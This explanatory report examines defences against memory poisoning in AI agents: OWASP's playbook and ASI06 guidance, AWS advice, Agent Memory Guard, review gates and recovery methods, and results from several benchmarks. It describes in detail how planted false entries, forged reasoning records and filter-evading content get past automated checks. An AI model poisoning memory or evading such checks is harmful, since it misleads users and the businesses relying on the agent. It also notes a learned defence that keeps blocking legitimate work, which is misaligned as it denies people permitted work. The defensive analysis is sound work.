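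The most demanding control is "multi-agent and external validation" of any change that will persist across sessions. A second agent and an outside check would have to confirm the 90-day claim, so the first agent could not confirm its own mistake. How much this helps depends on how independent the checks are. Suppose each of two validators misses 30% of false entries (an invented figure). If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of false entries (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they run on the same model and read the same email, they may miss the same entries, and the figure could stay close to 30%.

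Step 1 also includes "probabilistic truth-checking" against trusted sources. OWASP doesn't explain the term, but presumably the system estimates how likely a claim is to be true and stores it if the estimate is high enough. This suits the shop, which has an official returns policy to compare with, but many other memories have no such source. For example, the check could not expose the false invoice preference in the *MemoryDojo* example, because no reference source records what a user wants and the system would have to ask the user.

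The other controls in Step 1 limit the damage from an entry that gets through. Builders should separate sessions, let agents retrieve only what the current task needs, log access to memory, and limit how long the system keeps an entry. OWASP bases that last limit on how sensitive the data is, so a false returns policy, which isn't sensitive, could stay for years.

### Step 2: suspect entries already in memory

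Some false entries will get past Step 1. OWASP recommends looking for them by monitoring the memory logs for unexpected updates, unauthorised access and unusually frequent rewriting. An alarm for frequent rewriting could well detect the searchable-memory attack in *Zombie Agents*, which depends on many copies of the same instruction, but it would probably miss a single well-written entry, which was enough for the attack in *Hidden in Memory*.

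The system should rerun the validation on any suspect entry. OWASP also recommends periodically checking whether all stored entries are true. These checks would help with legitimate entries that have gone out of date, such as ChatGPT's memory of the trip to Singapore.

Read strictly, Step 1 requires multi-agent *and* external validation for a new entry, while Step 2 requires multi-agent *or* external validation for a suspect one. The difference may just be a mistake. The document also gives the number of playbooks as five when it contains six, and it prints one of Playbook 2's controls twice.

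A bigger gap is that Playbook 2 doesn't mention quarantine for suspect entries. A builder who followed it exactly could leave the 90-day note available to every customer while another agent ran the second check.

If the entry turns out to be false, OWASP tells builders to roll the memory back to a snapshot of an earlier validated state. Say the agent stored the note on 3 March and the shop found it on 20 March. Restoring the snapshot from 2 March removes the note and everything derived from it in that memory store, but also more than two weeks of legitimate entries. If the shop has the date wrong, the snapshot may still contain the note. Rollback also doesn't reverse refunds already paid or recall documents already sent to other people's agents.

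OWASP says the snapshots should be "AI-generated" but gives no reason. Ordinary database software can copy a memory store exactly. An agent that wrote the copy itself might omit or rephrase things, so builders would do better to ignore the term "AI-generated".

### Step 3: limits on the spread of false knowledge

OWASP calls the controls in Step 3 detective, but the most important one is preventive. It tells builders to limit the spread of knowledge from unverified sources, so that an agent "does not use low-trust inputs for decision-making". Applied literally, this would stop a support agent from answering most of its email. A workable version would let the agent read and answer a customer's message but not approve a refund based on what the message claims about policy. Builders have to decide which inputs count as low-trust and which steps count as decisions.

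This limit also seems redundant given Step 1, because if only trusted sources could write to memory, there would be no unverified entries to restrict. The two are consistent if the limit is a fallback for when the Step 1 check fails or when the builder has chosen to store unverified material because it is useful.

Lineage and version control make repairs more precise. With lineage, the shop can trace which conversation records and summaries came from the 90-day note and remove only those. Version control keeps earlier versions of each entry, so the shop can see that "30 days" became "90 days" on 3 March and undo that one change.

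Lineage is hard to record accurately. Software can log which entries were in the model's input when the agent wrote a new one, but not which of them the model used. A search for the note's descendants will therefore also return unrelated entries written in the same session.

Step 3 includes one more truth check, on whether new knowledge "aligns with previously established facts". This protects a memory that is already correct. But if the 90-day note entered memory first, it is the established fact, and the check would count against the correction. It would also count against real changes, such as a shop extending its returns period.

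### Does OWASP ask for human review?

A builder could satisfy every control in Playbook 2 with software alone. The word "human" does not appear in the playbook, and although "external validation" could include a person, OWASP doesn't require one.

The case for human review rests on other parts of the document. Under T5, OWASP doesn't say who should carry out the second validation before a critical decision, but it says this validation will face the same scaling limits as human oversight and need similar solutions. That suggests people would do at least some of the work. Playbook 5, which is about protecting human reviewers from overload, mentions review queues ordered by risk. OWASP says memory integrity belongs in both Playbook 2 and Playbook 5, but none of the controls in Playbook 5 mentions memory.

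Two other playbooks touch on the subject. Playbook 3 calls for "memory definitions" to be peer reviewed like program code. The term presumably refers to the rules for what an agent stores, not the individual entries. Playbook 6 tells builders to isolate the memory of an agent that has gone rogue, which is similar to quarantine but applies to a whole agent rather than one doubtful note.

Builders who send suspect outputs to a reviewer before storage are therefore combining these parts themselves. This is sensible and consistent with the document, but Playbook 2 doesn't prescribe it, so a company that relies entirely on automated validation isn't departing from the playbook.

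The parts also differ in when validation happens, which is before storage in Playbook 2 and before a critical decision in T5. If the shop followed only T5 and counted only refunds as critical decisions, its agent could store the 90-day note and quote it to customers for weeks before anyone checked it.

### The nine guidelines in ASI06

The ASI06 entry in the Top 10 has its own list of controls. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes them one by one while applying them to an app he built. In brief:

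1. Encrypt memory in storage and in transit, and give each user or program only the access it needs.
2. Scan every memory write and model output for malicious or sensitive content before storage, using both fixed rules and AI.
3. Keep users' sessions and different subject areas apart.
4. Accept only authenticated, curated sources, limit access by task, and keep sensitive data for less time.
5. Require a source for each entry, and look for suspicious updates.
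6. Don't let an agent's own outputs go back into trusted memory automatically.
7. Run adversarial tests, keep snapshots and versions, and require human review for high-risk actions. Shared stores also need separate areas for each customer, trust scores, and support for rollback or quarantine.
8. Let unverified memories expire.
9. Rank memories by trust when retrieving them, and require two separate signs of reliability before using a high-impact one.

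Much of this repeats Playbook 2, but some additions are useful. Expiry now depends on whether anyone has verified the entry, which addresses the false returns policy that was not sensitive enough to delete. Quarantine and adversarial testing now appear by name. Adversarial testing would at least show builders whether their own defences work.

ASI06 also goes further on human review, but it does not require a person to approve memories before the agent stores them. Guideline 7 requires review of high-risk actions, not of memories. Guideline 9 gives a provenance score and a "human-verified tag" as examples of the two signs of reliability. A person who adds the tag has reviewed the entry, but this could happen long after the agent stored it, and a builder could choose two other signs.

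The quoted guidelines don't mention lineage or validation by a second agent, so a builder who wants those also needs Playbook 2.

### Putting the guidelines into practice

Velida's app, Biotrackr, has a chat agent that answers questions about his health data and saves the conversations. Velida checked the app against the list, and most of the controls he already had were ordinary security measures. His database provider encrypts everything by default, the agent's account can reach only that one database, and each conversation has its own partition. He keeps the system prompt under version control.

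Biotrackr lacked most of the controls that check the content of memory. It saved messages without scanning them and kept conversations indefinitely. It had no alerts for unusual activity, no tests with poisoned histories and no trust scores. Velida reasonably considers trust scores unimportant for an app with a single user. One hobby project can't show how larger companies are doing, but they may well have encryption but lack these checks too, because encryption comes with the platform, while someone has to design a trust score.

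Biotrackr also shows why the sixth guideline is hard to meet. Velida considers it met because the app saves the agent's replies but not the raw tool results. But he concedes that those replies return to the model's input whenever a user continues an old conversation. A reply can repeat a false statement from a tool result, so leaving out the raw result gives limited protection.

For the missing controls, Velida sketches some code, and this is where a builder has to supply numbers that OWASP does not. In one sketch, trust in a message declines with its age in days, d:

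trust after d days = starting trust × e^(−0.01d)

The agent stops seeing a message when trust falls below 0.5, unless a person has verified it. An unverified message that starts with full trust of 1 disappears after ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 days. Doubling the rate of decline to 0.02 would cut this to about 35 days. Neither figure is obviously right, because a false claim can do a lot of harm in 69 days and true claims disappear as quickly as false ones.

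Another sketch implements the rule about two signs of reliability. A message must have a trust score of at least 0.7, and it must either have been verified by a person or be less than 24 hours old. New messages start with full trust, so a planted message would pass both tests on the day it arrived without anyone checking it. Velida presumably added the exception for recent messages because an agent that ignored everything said today would be useless. Anyone who implements the guideline will face the same conflict.

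His sketch of a content scan searches for a few phrases from known attacks. If it finds one, the app would either save the message with a flag or reject it. The sketch has no option to hold the message until somebody has reviewed it.

### Missing evidence and newer documents

In Playbook 2, OWASP doesn't specify what rate of memory changes is suspicious, what score should make an entry fail a truth check, or who should settle a disagreement between two validators. Some of these gaps are unavoidable in advice meant for every kind of agent, since a hospital and a travel agency need different thresholds. OWASP has less excuse for reporting no experiments on whether the controls work, separately or together, or on how many legitimate memories they would block.

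Other research is relevant to a few of the playbook's recommendations. The clean-up experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues favours checks before storage. Xiong, Lin and colleagues got mixed results with a language model's approval, which is less encouraging for validation by a second model.

OWASP has published several documents since December 2025, but they do not seem to change the basic advice. A new edition of its separate Top 10 for LLM applications came out in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although they know of relatively few incidents. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists the ten categories, which include data and model poisoning and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. None is specifically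 about an agent's memory, so ASI06 remains the more relevant entry.

The Agent Control Standard followed in September 2026. According to OWASP's *Resources Library*, it starts from the idea that companies cannot rely on black-box agents and that agents should be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable". That fits the logging and lineage controls in Playbook 2 and does not conflict with the others. Builders are more likely to find new detail on memory in the third part of *GenAI Data Security Best Practices v2*, which, according to the library, covers AI memory and vector stores with "tiered controls".

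OWASP has also started to supply software. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06, an open-source program that checks each memory write and can quarantine suspect entries.

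## How does a review step for suspect outputs work?

A review gate immediately admits most of the entries an agent tries to store and quarantines the doubtful ones until a reviewer has looked at them. Builders can also place a gate at the point where an agent retrieves an entry or is about to act on it.

### From candidate entry to decision

The gate first attaches provenance, a record of where the candidate entry came from. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* tells builders to keep the agent, session, time and source with each held entry. *MemLineage* (2026), a research design for tracing memories, adds a hash of the source material (a short code that changes if the material does) and a list of the parent entries from which the agent derived the new one. The software around the model should fill in these fields, because hostile text could persuade the model to name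 a false source.

Next, AWS recommends checking the entry's format, scanning it for injected instructions and forbidden topics, and then asking whether it fits the current task.

The gate then estimates the entry's risk from its source, its content and the harm it could do if false. A simple method gives each of these 0 to 3 points and holds any entry with a total of 4 or more. The points in this table are only examples.

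| Candidate entry | Source | Content | Consequence | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer says she prefers email to phone calls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allow |
| A customer says the shop accepts returns for 90 days | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Quarantine |
| The same 90-day claim, wrongly labelled as a manager's | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Allow |

The source score depends on the subject, since a customer knows her own preferences best but doesn't set the shop's policy. The wording adds no points here because it doesn't look suspicious. The gate holds the 90-day claim only because of who made it and the harm it could do, so one wrong label would let it through.

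OWASP's Agent Memory Guard has four possible outcomes. It can allow an entry, redact part of it, quarantine it or block it. A gate with these outcomes could work as follows:

```
When an agent proposes an entry:
    record its source, author, session, time and parent entries
    if it is clearly malicious: block it and log the attempt
    if it contains a password or key: redact that part
    if a parent entry is in quarantine, or the risk is 4 or more:
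        quarantine the entry and notify a reviewer
    otherwise: make the entry active

When a reviewer decides on a quarantined entry:
    release: make it active
    correct: make a corrected version active and log the original
    reject:  remove it from memory and keep a copy in the log

When any agent searches memory:
    return active entries only
```

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a working version of the reviewer's part. The open-source program connects to several existing memory systems. It stores a pending entry in the same database as the active ones, but with a marker that hides it from every search. The reviewer sees how the proposed entry would change the current memory and can approve the entry, reject it, merge it with an existing one, or delete an older entry that it replaces.

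In memorywire, an entry goes to review if the agent asks for approval or if the entry matches a rule. The rule is safer, because an agent influenced by a hostile email may not ask. The program can also start allowing a type of entry automatically after the reviewer makes a set number of consistent decisions about it. This saves work, but an attacker might get a type of entry approved by first sending many harmless examples of it.

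The option to correct an entry matters when the agent has left something out. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, a benchmark that follows poisoned memories through to their removal, give the example of a supplier's PDF with payment instructions that apply only until 30 June. The agent stores the instructions without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. A reviewer who saw only the stored entry would have no reason to object. With the PDF at hand, the reviewer could add the missing date, or ask the supplier whether the instructions are genuine. (In the example, an attacker planted them.)

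### The false refund policy

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has three agents that share one memory, as in OWASP's refund-policy scenario. One answers email, one handles live chat and one approves refunds. On 3 March a customer writes that the shop now accepts returns for 90 days and asks for a refund on a jacket bought 75 days ago.

Without a gate, the email agent stores the note "returns accepted for 90 days". The chat agent retrieves the note and repeats it to another customer, and the system saves a record of that chat. The refund agent then looks up the policy, finds both the note and the chat record, which seem to confirm each other, and refunds the jacket.

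With a gate, the email agent proposes the same note, but the gate gives it 5 points and quarantines it. The chat and refund agents find only the official 30-day policy. The builder might want to tell these agents that a question about returns is under review, so that they answer more carefully. The warning should leave out the 90-day figure, because a model that reads an unverified claim may use it despite the warning.

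The email agent still has the customer's message in its context window, so it may rely on the claim for the rest of the session. A gate on memory cannot prevent this, so the shop needs a separate rule that the agent answers policy questions from active entries and passes disputed refunds to staff. The agent can then tell the customer that someone is checking and continue with its other email.

The agent will also try to save a record of this conversation. If the record mentions the customer's "right to a refund under the 90-day policy", the claim has bypassed the gate. The outline above prevents this by quarantining any entry that has a parent in quarantine. If a second customer makes the same claim, the system should add the message to the case already under review and not treat it as confirmation, since both messages could come from the same person.

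The next morning a reviewer compares the note with the shop's official policy and rejects it. The reviewer could instead correct it to "on 3 March a customer asked for a refund after 75 days, believing that the limit was 90", which is true and doesn't misstate the policy.

But the customer might be right. If the shop has just extended its returns period and nobody has updated the official entry, the agents will give customers the wrong answer until the reviewer releases the note. The reviewer must then also withdraw the 30-day entry, or searches will return both.

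### Checking when the agent writes, reads or acts

*The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of defences against memory poisoning, groups them by whether they act when the agent stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before an entry affects a decision. A review step can run at any of these points.

| Position | Effect on the refund example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
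| Write | Quarantines the note on 3 March | Claims from sources without authority, before any agent copies them | Direct changes to memory files; facts that later go out of date; entries that are harmful only in combination |
| Read | Keeps the note out of the chat agent's input | Expired or withdrawn entries; contradictions; entries older than the gate | False entries whose source is missing or wrong |
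| Action | Stops the refund | Listed actions that depend on unverified entries | Bad advice; actions that nobody thought to list |

Dash and colleagues argue for defences at the write stage because a poisoned entry can look exactly like a valid fact or policy. The text looks the same at every stage, so this similarity alone is not a reason to check early. Checking at the write stage helps because, as with summaries, the gate still has the email and its sender, and no other entries depend on the claim yet.

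A write gate examines entries before anyone knows how agents will use them. Suppose one entry gives partner companies 90 days to return goods, and another, stored a month later, lists a certain customer as a partner. Each looks harmless alone, but together they give that customer a refund. A write gate would also miss direct changes to memory files, like those MemoryTrap made.

A read gate can compare an entry with the current request and with the other search results. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of memories that remain in use after someone has withdrawn them, suggests checking whether retrieved records are still valid before the agent sees them. Other designs described in *The Price of Safety* give less weight to untrusted entries, or have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. A person can rarely review an entry at this stage because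 a user is waiting for a reply, so in practice the gate has to leave out a doubtful entry and send it for review afterwards.

An action gate checks the memories behind a particular step. *MemLineage* blocks a sensitive action if an entry used to justify it derives too strongly from outside material. In the shop, the gate would trace the 90-day note to the customer's email and block the payment. But almost every refund begins with a customer's email, so a gate that blocked every action with an outside source anywhere in its history would stop almost all refunds. The gate therefore has to distinguish a request for a refund from a claim about the rules for refunds.

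The *MemSecBench* results support a check at this point. Malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and influenced the agent's decision in 53.7%. The full attack, including the intended harm, succeeded in 50.3%, so attacks rarely failed once the content had influenced the decision. But an action gate would not stop the chat agent from telling customers about the 90 days unless the shop counted policy statements as sensitive actions.

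For a shared refund policy, gates on writing and acting work well together. The write gate protects all the agents from the false note, and the action gate protects the shop's money if the note gets through. Sunil and colleagues propose a different combination, in which the system gives each entry a trust score and uses it both when storing the entry and when retrieving it.

### Failing closed and failing open

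Sometimes a gate produces no decision because a checking program has crashed, the evidence is unclear or no reviewer is available. A gate that fails closed then keeps the entry or action on hold, while one that fails open lets it through.

The better choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an entry is false. Let L be the loss from releasing it if it is false, and B the loss from holding it if it is true. Ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time, holding is better when:

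p × L > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + L)

Suppose a false returns policy would cost the shop $500 before anyone noticed, while a short delay in learning a true one would cost $5. The shop should then hold the entry if the chance that it is false is above 5/505, or about 1%. For a preference about date formats, a false entry might cost $1 and a missing one $2, so the shop should hold the entry only if the chance that it is false is above two thirds.

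Failing closed, which means holding a suspect output until it is reviewed, is sometimes the riskier option. If a customer tells a food shop's agent that he is allergic to nuts, holding the note could be dangerous, while saving a false note would only make the agent avoid nuts unnecessarily. Delaying an action can also be dangerous. A refund can usually wait a day, but an agent that shuts down overheating machinery may have to act at once.

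Suspect entries that nobody reviews within the time limit should expire. If the gate instead released them after three days, for example, an attacker could fill the queue with suspect entries and wait for the limit to pass. An attacker could still flood the queue to make honest entries expire, which would stop the agent from learning, but this usually does less damage than letting false entries in.

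### Recovery after a bad entry gets through

Suppose the gate wrongly releases the 90-day note on 3 March and the shop discovers the mistake on 20 March. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, advises builders to quarantine the entry and record its lineage before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what the entry affected.

The shop then follows the lineage to the note's descendants, such as chat records and the monthly summary. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes withdrawing all the descendants before repairing any of them, so that no agent can retrieve a bad summary during the repair. The system then rebuilds what it can from material that is still valid. It makes a rebuilt entry available again only after checking that entry and any others it depends on. The monthly summary, for example, could return without its sentence about refunds.

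Zhao and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena. Exposure to invalidated memories was between 69.8% and 94.3% in systems that did not repair derived entries, and zero with MEMOREPAIR. The method also recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of the valid entries that a full repair would have, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

However, these results assume complete provenance, and few shops will have that. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that recovery covers only the descendants somebody has discovered. If the note has ten descendants and the shop finds and deletes eight, the other two can produce more, as in the reproduction model above. It is therefore worth asking the agents about returns again after the repair and checking what they retrieve.

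Repairing memory does not reverse what the agents have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, distinguishes between restoring stored information, compensating for a partly completed task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The shop can cancel refunds that it has approved but not yet paid. Some other effects are harder or impossible to undo:

- The shop can ask customers to return refunds already paid, but they may refuse.
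- It can send corrections to customers who were told 90 days, but some will already have relied on the answer.
- Other companies' agents may have stored the claim from documents that the shop sent them.
- If an agent has leaked a password, the shop can replace the password but cannot make the old one secret again.

The shop can draw up its own list only if its software logs which memory entries each action relied on when the action takes place. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it surveyed. In the vast majority of them, an operator who discovered a poisoned record after an irreversible action would have no definite list of decisions to repair.

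### Selective deletion or full rollback

The shop can delete the note and its descendants or restore the whole memory from the 2 March snapshot. Restoring the snapshot also removes descendants that nobody has found. But if the agents store 200 entries a day, the shop would lose roughly 3,500 entries to remove perhaps a few dozen bad ones.

Selective deletion keeps more of the memory but is easy to get wrong. *MemSecBench* tested it in 24 set-ups, combining two agent programs, four memory systems and three models, with 310 attack cases for each. After each successful poisoning, it asked the agent to clean up its memory without identifying the false entry. The agents more often removed too much than left the poison in place. On average, they removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required legitimate memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

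The results varied widely with the set-up. The memory system A-MEM had both the best result, 93.26% with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, and the worst, 21.23% with HERMES and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A builder therefore cannot tell from the memory system alone whether repairs will work. The test was strict, since losing a single required memory counted as a failure.

Deletion works better when the false entry is already known. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted the known poisoned entry from the store, then ran the search and the model again. At each of three difficulty levels, more than 90% of the poisoned responses returned to normal. Much of the difficulty in *MemSecBench* may therefore lie in telling the bad entry from legitimate ones, which provenance can help with.

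Munirathinam tested recovery on PurgeBench, a benchmark he built himself, which plants 30 malicious entries in a memory store. Its score combines E, the success in removing the poison, U, the usefulness that remains, and R, the resistance to the poison coming back:

score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because U is zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest of the seven methods tried, at 0.64. This result favours memorywire, which records the source of each entry, and Munirathinam designed both memorywire and the test. The result is still plausible, because planted facts often differ from legitimate ones more in source than in wording.

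If the shop treated all customer email as one source, deleting by source would erase every customer's preferences. More detailed records allow a narrower deletion. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for several agents, records which agent created each entry and every later change to it, so an operator can isolate everything one agent wrote.

A poisoned memory can come from a trusted source and be legitimate except for an embedded instruction. No automatic method in PurgeBench could remove such an instruction without also destroying the legitimate part. The recovery tool in memorywire quarantines these entries and leaves the decision to a person, who can keep the fact and delete the instruction.

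The two approaches can also be combined. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, lists replaying from a safe checkpoint as one possible way to recover. The shop would restore the snapshot from 2 March, then pass the later entries through the gate again, leaving out any derived from the note. This would save most of the 3,500 entries, but only if the shop had kept the originals and recorded how they depended on one another.

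### The AWS guidance

AWS says builders should check everything that enters memory, including tool results, messages between agents and the long-term records the system creates by merging older ones. If builders check only what users type, attackers can still poison memory through the other routes. AWS's own memory service extracts long-term memories in the background, so AWS recommends running its Guardrails filters before the conversation enters the service and again before the system consolidates it.

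AWS recommends blocking and logging clearly harmful entries and sending ambiguous ones to a separate queue so that "humans can review without blocking the pipeline". The agent keeps working without the ambiguous entries. AWS also recommends counting the entries that pass, fail or go into quarantine, and setting an alarm for an unusual rise in rejections.

The 90-day note might never reach this queue, because its format is normal, it contains no injected instruction, and a claim about returns fits the task of answering an email about returns. AWS tells builders to record the source of held entries for investigators, but does not make an untrusted source a reason to hold an entry. A builder could add that rule, or set the filters to treat changes to company policy as a forbidden topic.

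AWS tells builders to examine the queue regularly to find new kinds of attack and improve the filters. Its guidance does not specify who should review an entry, how soon, or how an approved entry gets back into memory, so builders have to design those steps themselves.

### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard checks reads from memory as well as writes. According to Help Net Security, it looks for injected instructions, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It also stores hashes of entries that should never change, to detect tampering. An operator can take snapshots of the memory and restore them.

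A policy file sets the response to each finding. The sample file in the program's documentation for version 0.2.2 blocks injected instructions and changes to protected entries, redacts secrets, and quarantines only entries of unusual size. It allows everything else, including the 90-day note, which is a short, ordinary sentence. The shop could make its official returns policy unchangeable, but an agent could still save the false claim as a separate note, and a search might return both. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the program and leads the OWASP project, mentions a source-classification system that might help, but the sample file does not use it.

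The project's own benchmark has 55 cases, 40 attacks and 15 harmless ones. The guard caught 37 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms, with a median time of 59 microseconds per check. Two of the three attacks it missed were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern it checks for. The other was an entry of 58,913 bytes, just under the size limit.

Fifteen harmless cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the guard wrongly flagged 18% of harmless entries, it would still pass 15 in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 18%. A service that stores 1,000 harmless entries a day could have anywhere from no false alarms to about 180 each day.

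The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. Gudur selected them by hand, and they fall into four categories that match the guard's detectors: injected instructions, tampering with protected entries, leaked data and unusual size. None of these categories covers a plain false statement, so the 92.5% doesn't show how the guard would handle the refund policy. When Munirathinam used the detectors to clean up the false memories in PurgeBench, they scored 0.036, close to the score of zero for doing nothing. That test may also be biased, but its result fits the way the detectors work.

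Gudur acknowledges some of these limits, calling the current detectors "a first layer" and noting that attackers can read the published rules and encode sensitive data to disguise it. The project plans to test the guard against attackers who know its rules and to add detection based on meaning.

Gudur writes in *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* that the UK government's Inspect evaluation framework has adopted the guard. But the framework's public collection, Inspect Evals, contains *AgentThreatBench*, a separate benchmark by Gudur that tests whether agents resist attacks. Evaluators can therefore use the benchmark, but its inclusion is not evidence that the UK government uses or has tested the guard.

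The size of that benchmark is also in doubt. Gudur says in *The UK Government Just Merged This Open-Source AI Security Benchmark* that it has more than 200 attack payloads. The version Inspect Evals documents has 24 samples, including harmless ones, and only ten of the 24 concern memory poisoning.

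## How well can automated checks recognise poisoned entries?

A review gate can hold a poisoned entry only if a check flags it. Automated checks are fairly good at finding planted text that contains commands or resembles attacks their designers have studied. They are much worse at finding plain false statements, because a sentence such as "the shop accepts returns for 90 days" reads the same whether or not it is true.

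An entry may also be harmless until a certain request arrives. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems sensible until someone sends a phishing email. The paper cites Agent Security Bench, an earlier set of tests in which detectors based on advanced language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

Sometimes none of the entries in a poisoned memory is false, so a check that examines them one at a time would find nothing false. *MemForm* tested agents that turn past experiences into general policies. One test used genuine experiences that were valid only in a certain context. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the right action for 99.4% of requests within that context but for 26.7% of requests outside it. In another test, the researchers controlled which genuine experiences the agent kept. It chose the right action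 for 96.2% of requests when it learned from all of them, and for 28.8% when it learned from a misleading selection.

### Patterns and classifiers

The simplest checks look for phrases that often appear in attacks. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard relies largely on this method. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of good and bad text. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as a string of odd characters.

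Wei and colleagues compared several checks on the health-records agent EHRAgent, using the AgentPoison attack. They did not adapt the attack to any of the checks. The table gives the results on GPT-4o-mini with one of the two search methods they tried.

| Check | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success at the end of the task | Accuracy on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 83.0% |
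| Classifier | 100% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Language model as judge | 46.81% | 100% | 70.2% |
| A-MemGuard | 2.13% | 36.17% | 71.3% |

The classifier stopped none of the attacks and made the agent nearly useless for ordinary work. Simple screening did no better in *MemForm*, where a keyword filter left average attack success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 58.8% and a sanitisation check lowered it only to 58.5%.

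*MemPoison* reports better results. Without a defence, poisoned memories changed between 54.67% and 66.87% of responses, depending on the agent. A filter for unusual entries reduced this to 43.39%, and sanitisation to 27.27%. Without poisoning, accuracy was 94.02% with the filter and 92.98% with sanitisation, both within the range for undefended agents. How well a check works evidently depends a good deal on the kind of poisoning tested, and *MemForm* includes some kinds in which every record is genuine.

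A check can do very well against the attack it was built for. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies forged records of an agent's own reasoning, such as a note that someone has already validated a batch of patient data. The agent reads the note and skips the validation. The paper's defence, SENTINEL, scores each candidate entry on five warning signs and rejects it if the combined score is too high. One sign is a claim to match more earlier cases than the memory holds.

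SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero on health records, from 52% to 6% on question answering, and from 48% to zero on shopping. It also rejected none of 326 legitimate records, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, at least for records like these. But Karamchandani and colleagues took some of SENTINEL's warning signs from the attack's own templates. They report that in a preliminary test, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew how it worked.

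### Comparison with other memories

A-MemGuard compares the conclusions that different memories lead to. For each request, the agent retrieves several memories, four by default, and reasons separately with each one. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of facts and relations, then drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and the agent must revise any later plan that resembles one.

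Suppose the shop's refund agent retrieves three records of refunds refused after 30 days, along with the false note about 90 days. Three lines of reasoning lead to a refusal and one to a refund, so A-MemGuard drops the note. Like OWASP's check against established facts, this method would count against a note about a genuine change of policy, because it measures only whether the note agrees with the other records.

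Wei and colleagues say that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. This matches their retrieval results on health records, but their table shows that more than a third of attacks still succeeded at the end of the task. Across their four set-ups, final success fell by 64 to 94 percentage points on health records, but by only 5 to 19 points on question answering from reference documents. Against an attack like MINJA, which works through ordinary requests, success fell from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini.

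The effect on ordinary work was just as uneven, from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 14.1. Retrieving more memories helped. In one health-records test, retrieving eight memories instead of four reduced final attack success from 36.17% to 4.25%, although the model must do more reasoning for each extra memory.

A-MemGuard assumes that most retrieved memories have not been poisoned. Karamchandani and colleagues designed their attack with such defences in mind, and it succeeded in every health-records trial against A-MemGuard. Torres and colleagues separately object that a memory made up of facts contains no lines of reasoning to compare. If an agent has only one entry about where a user wants invoices sent, for example, it has nothing to compare that entry with.

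*MemForm* tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 50.6%, but the defence caused errors on 2.4% of requests that the agent had previously handled correctly. Nearly all of the improvement was against attacks that change the order in which an agent merges its experiences. The success rate of attacks that write false content directly to memory did not change.

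Later designs use other checks. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordination in the metadata of retrieved entries, because the content of a group of planted entries may look normal. *SuperLocalMemory* scores each source's trustworthiness by its past behaviour, but describes sources that behave well for a long time before turning malicious as the hardest to detect. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* checks claims before storing them and keeps contested ones separate, much like a quarantine. It aims to reduce errors in long conversations, whether or not anyone planted them.

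Defences that learn, as A-MemGuard does from its lessons, carry another risk. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a defence of this general kind can learn a rule that keeps blocking legitimate work.

### A second model as judge

A language model can also classify each entry as safe or unsafe. It can recognise a command in unfamiliar wording that a list of phrases would miss. But it cannot check an entry about the shop's returns policy unless the builder supplies that policy.

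In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the judge halved the attack's success at retrieval but prevented none of the final harm. In *MemForm*, a judge lowered average attack success from 58.8% to 57.5%. Task Shield, which checks whether instructions serve the user's task, lowered it to 54.3% and caused errors on 1.2% of requests.

These attackers did not adapt to the judge. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* likewise found that planted content remained substantially effective against filters, including a dedicated GPT-5.4 detector of memory manipulation, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

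Judges also reject legitimate entries. *The Price of Safety* measured this on five long conversations that contained no attacks, with a small Gemini model as both agent and judge. When the judge checked each message before storage, it blocked 0.4% of them. When it checked memories at retrieval, it dropped 2.2%, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, the content justified the decision in only two cases. A likely reason is that the judge at retrieval received a short extract without the original conversation.

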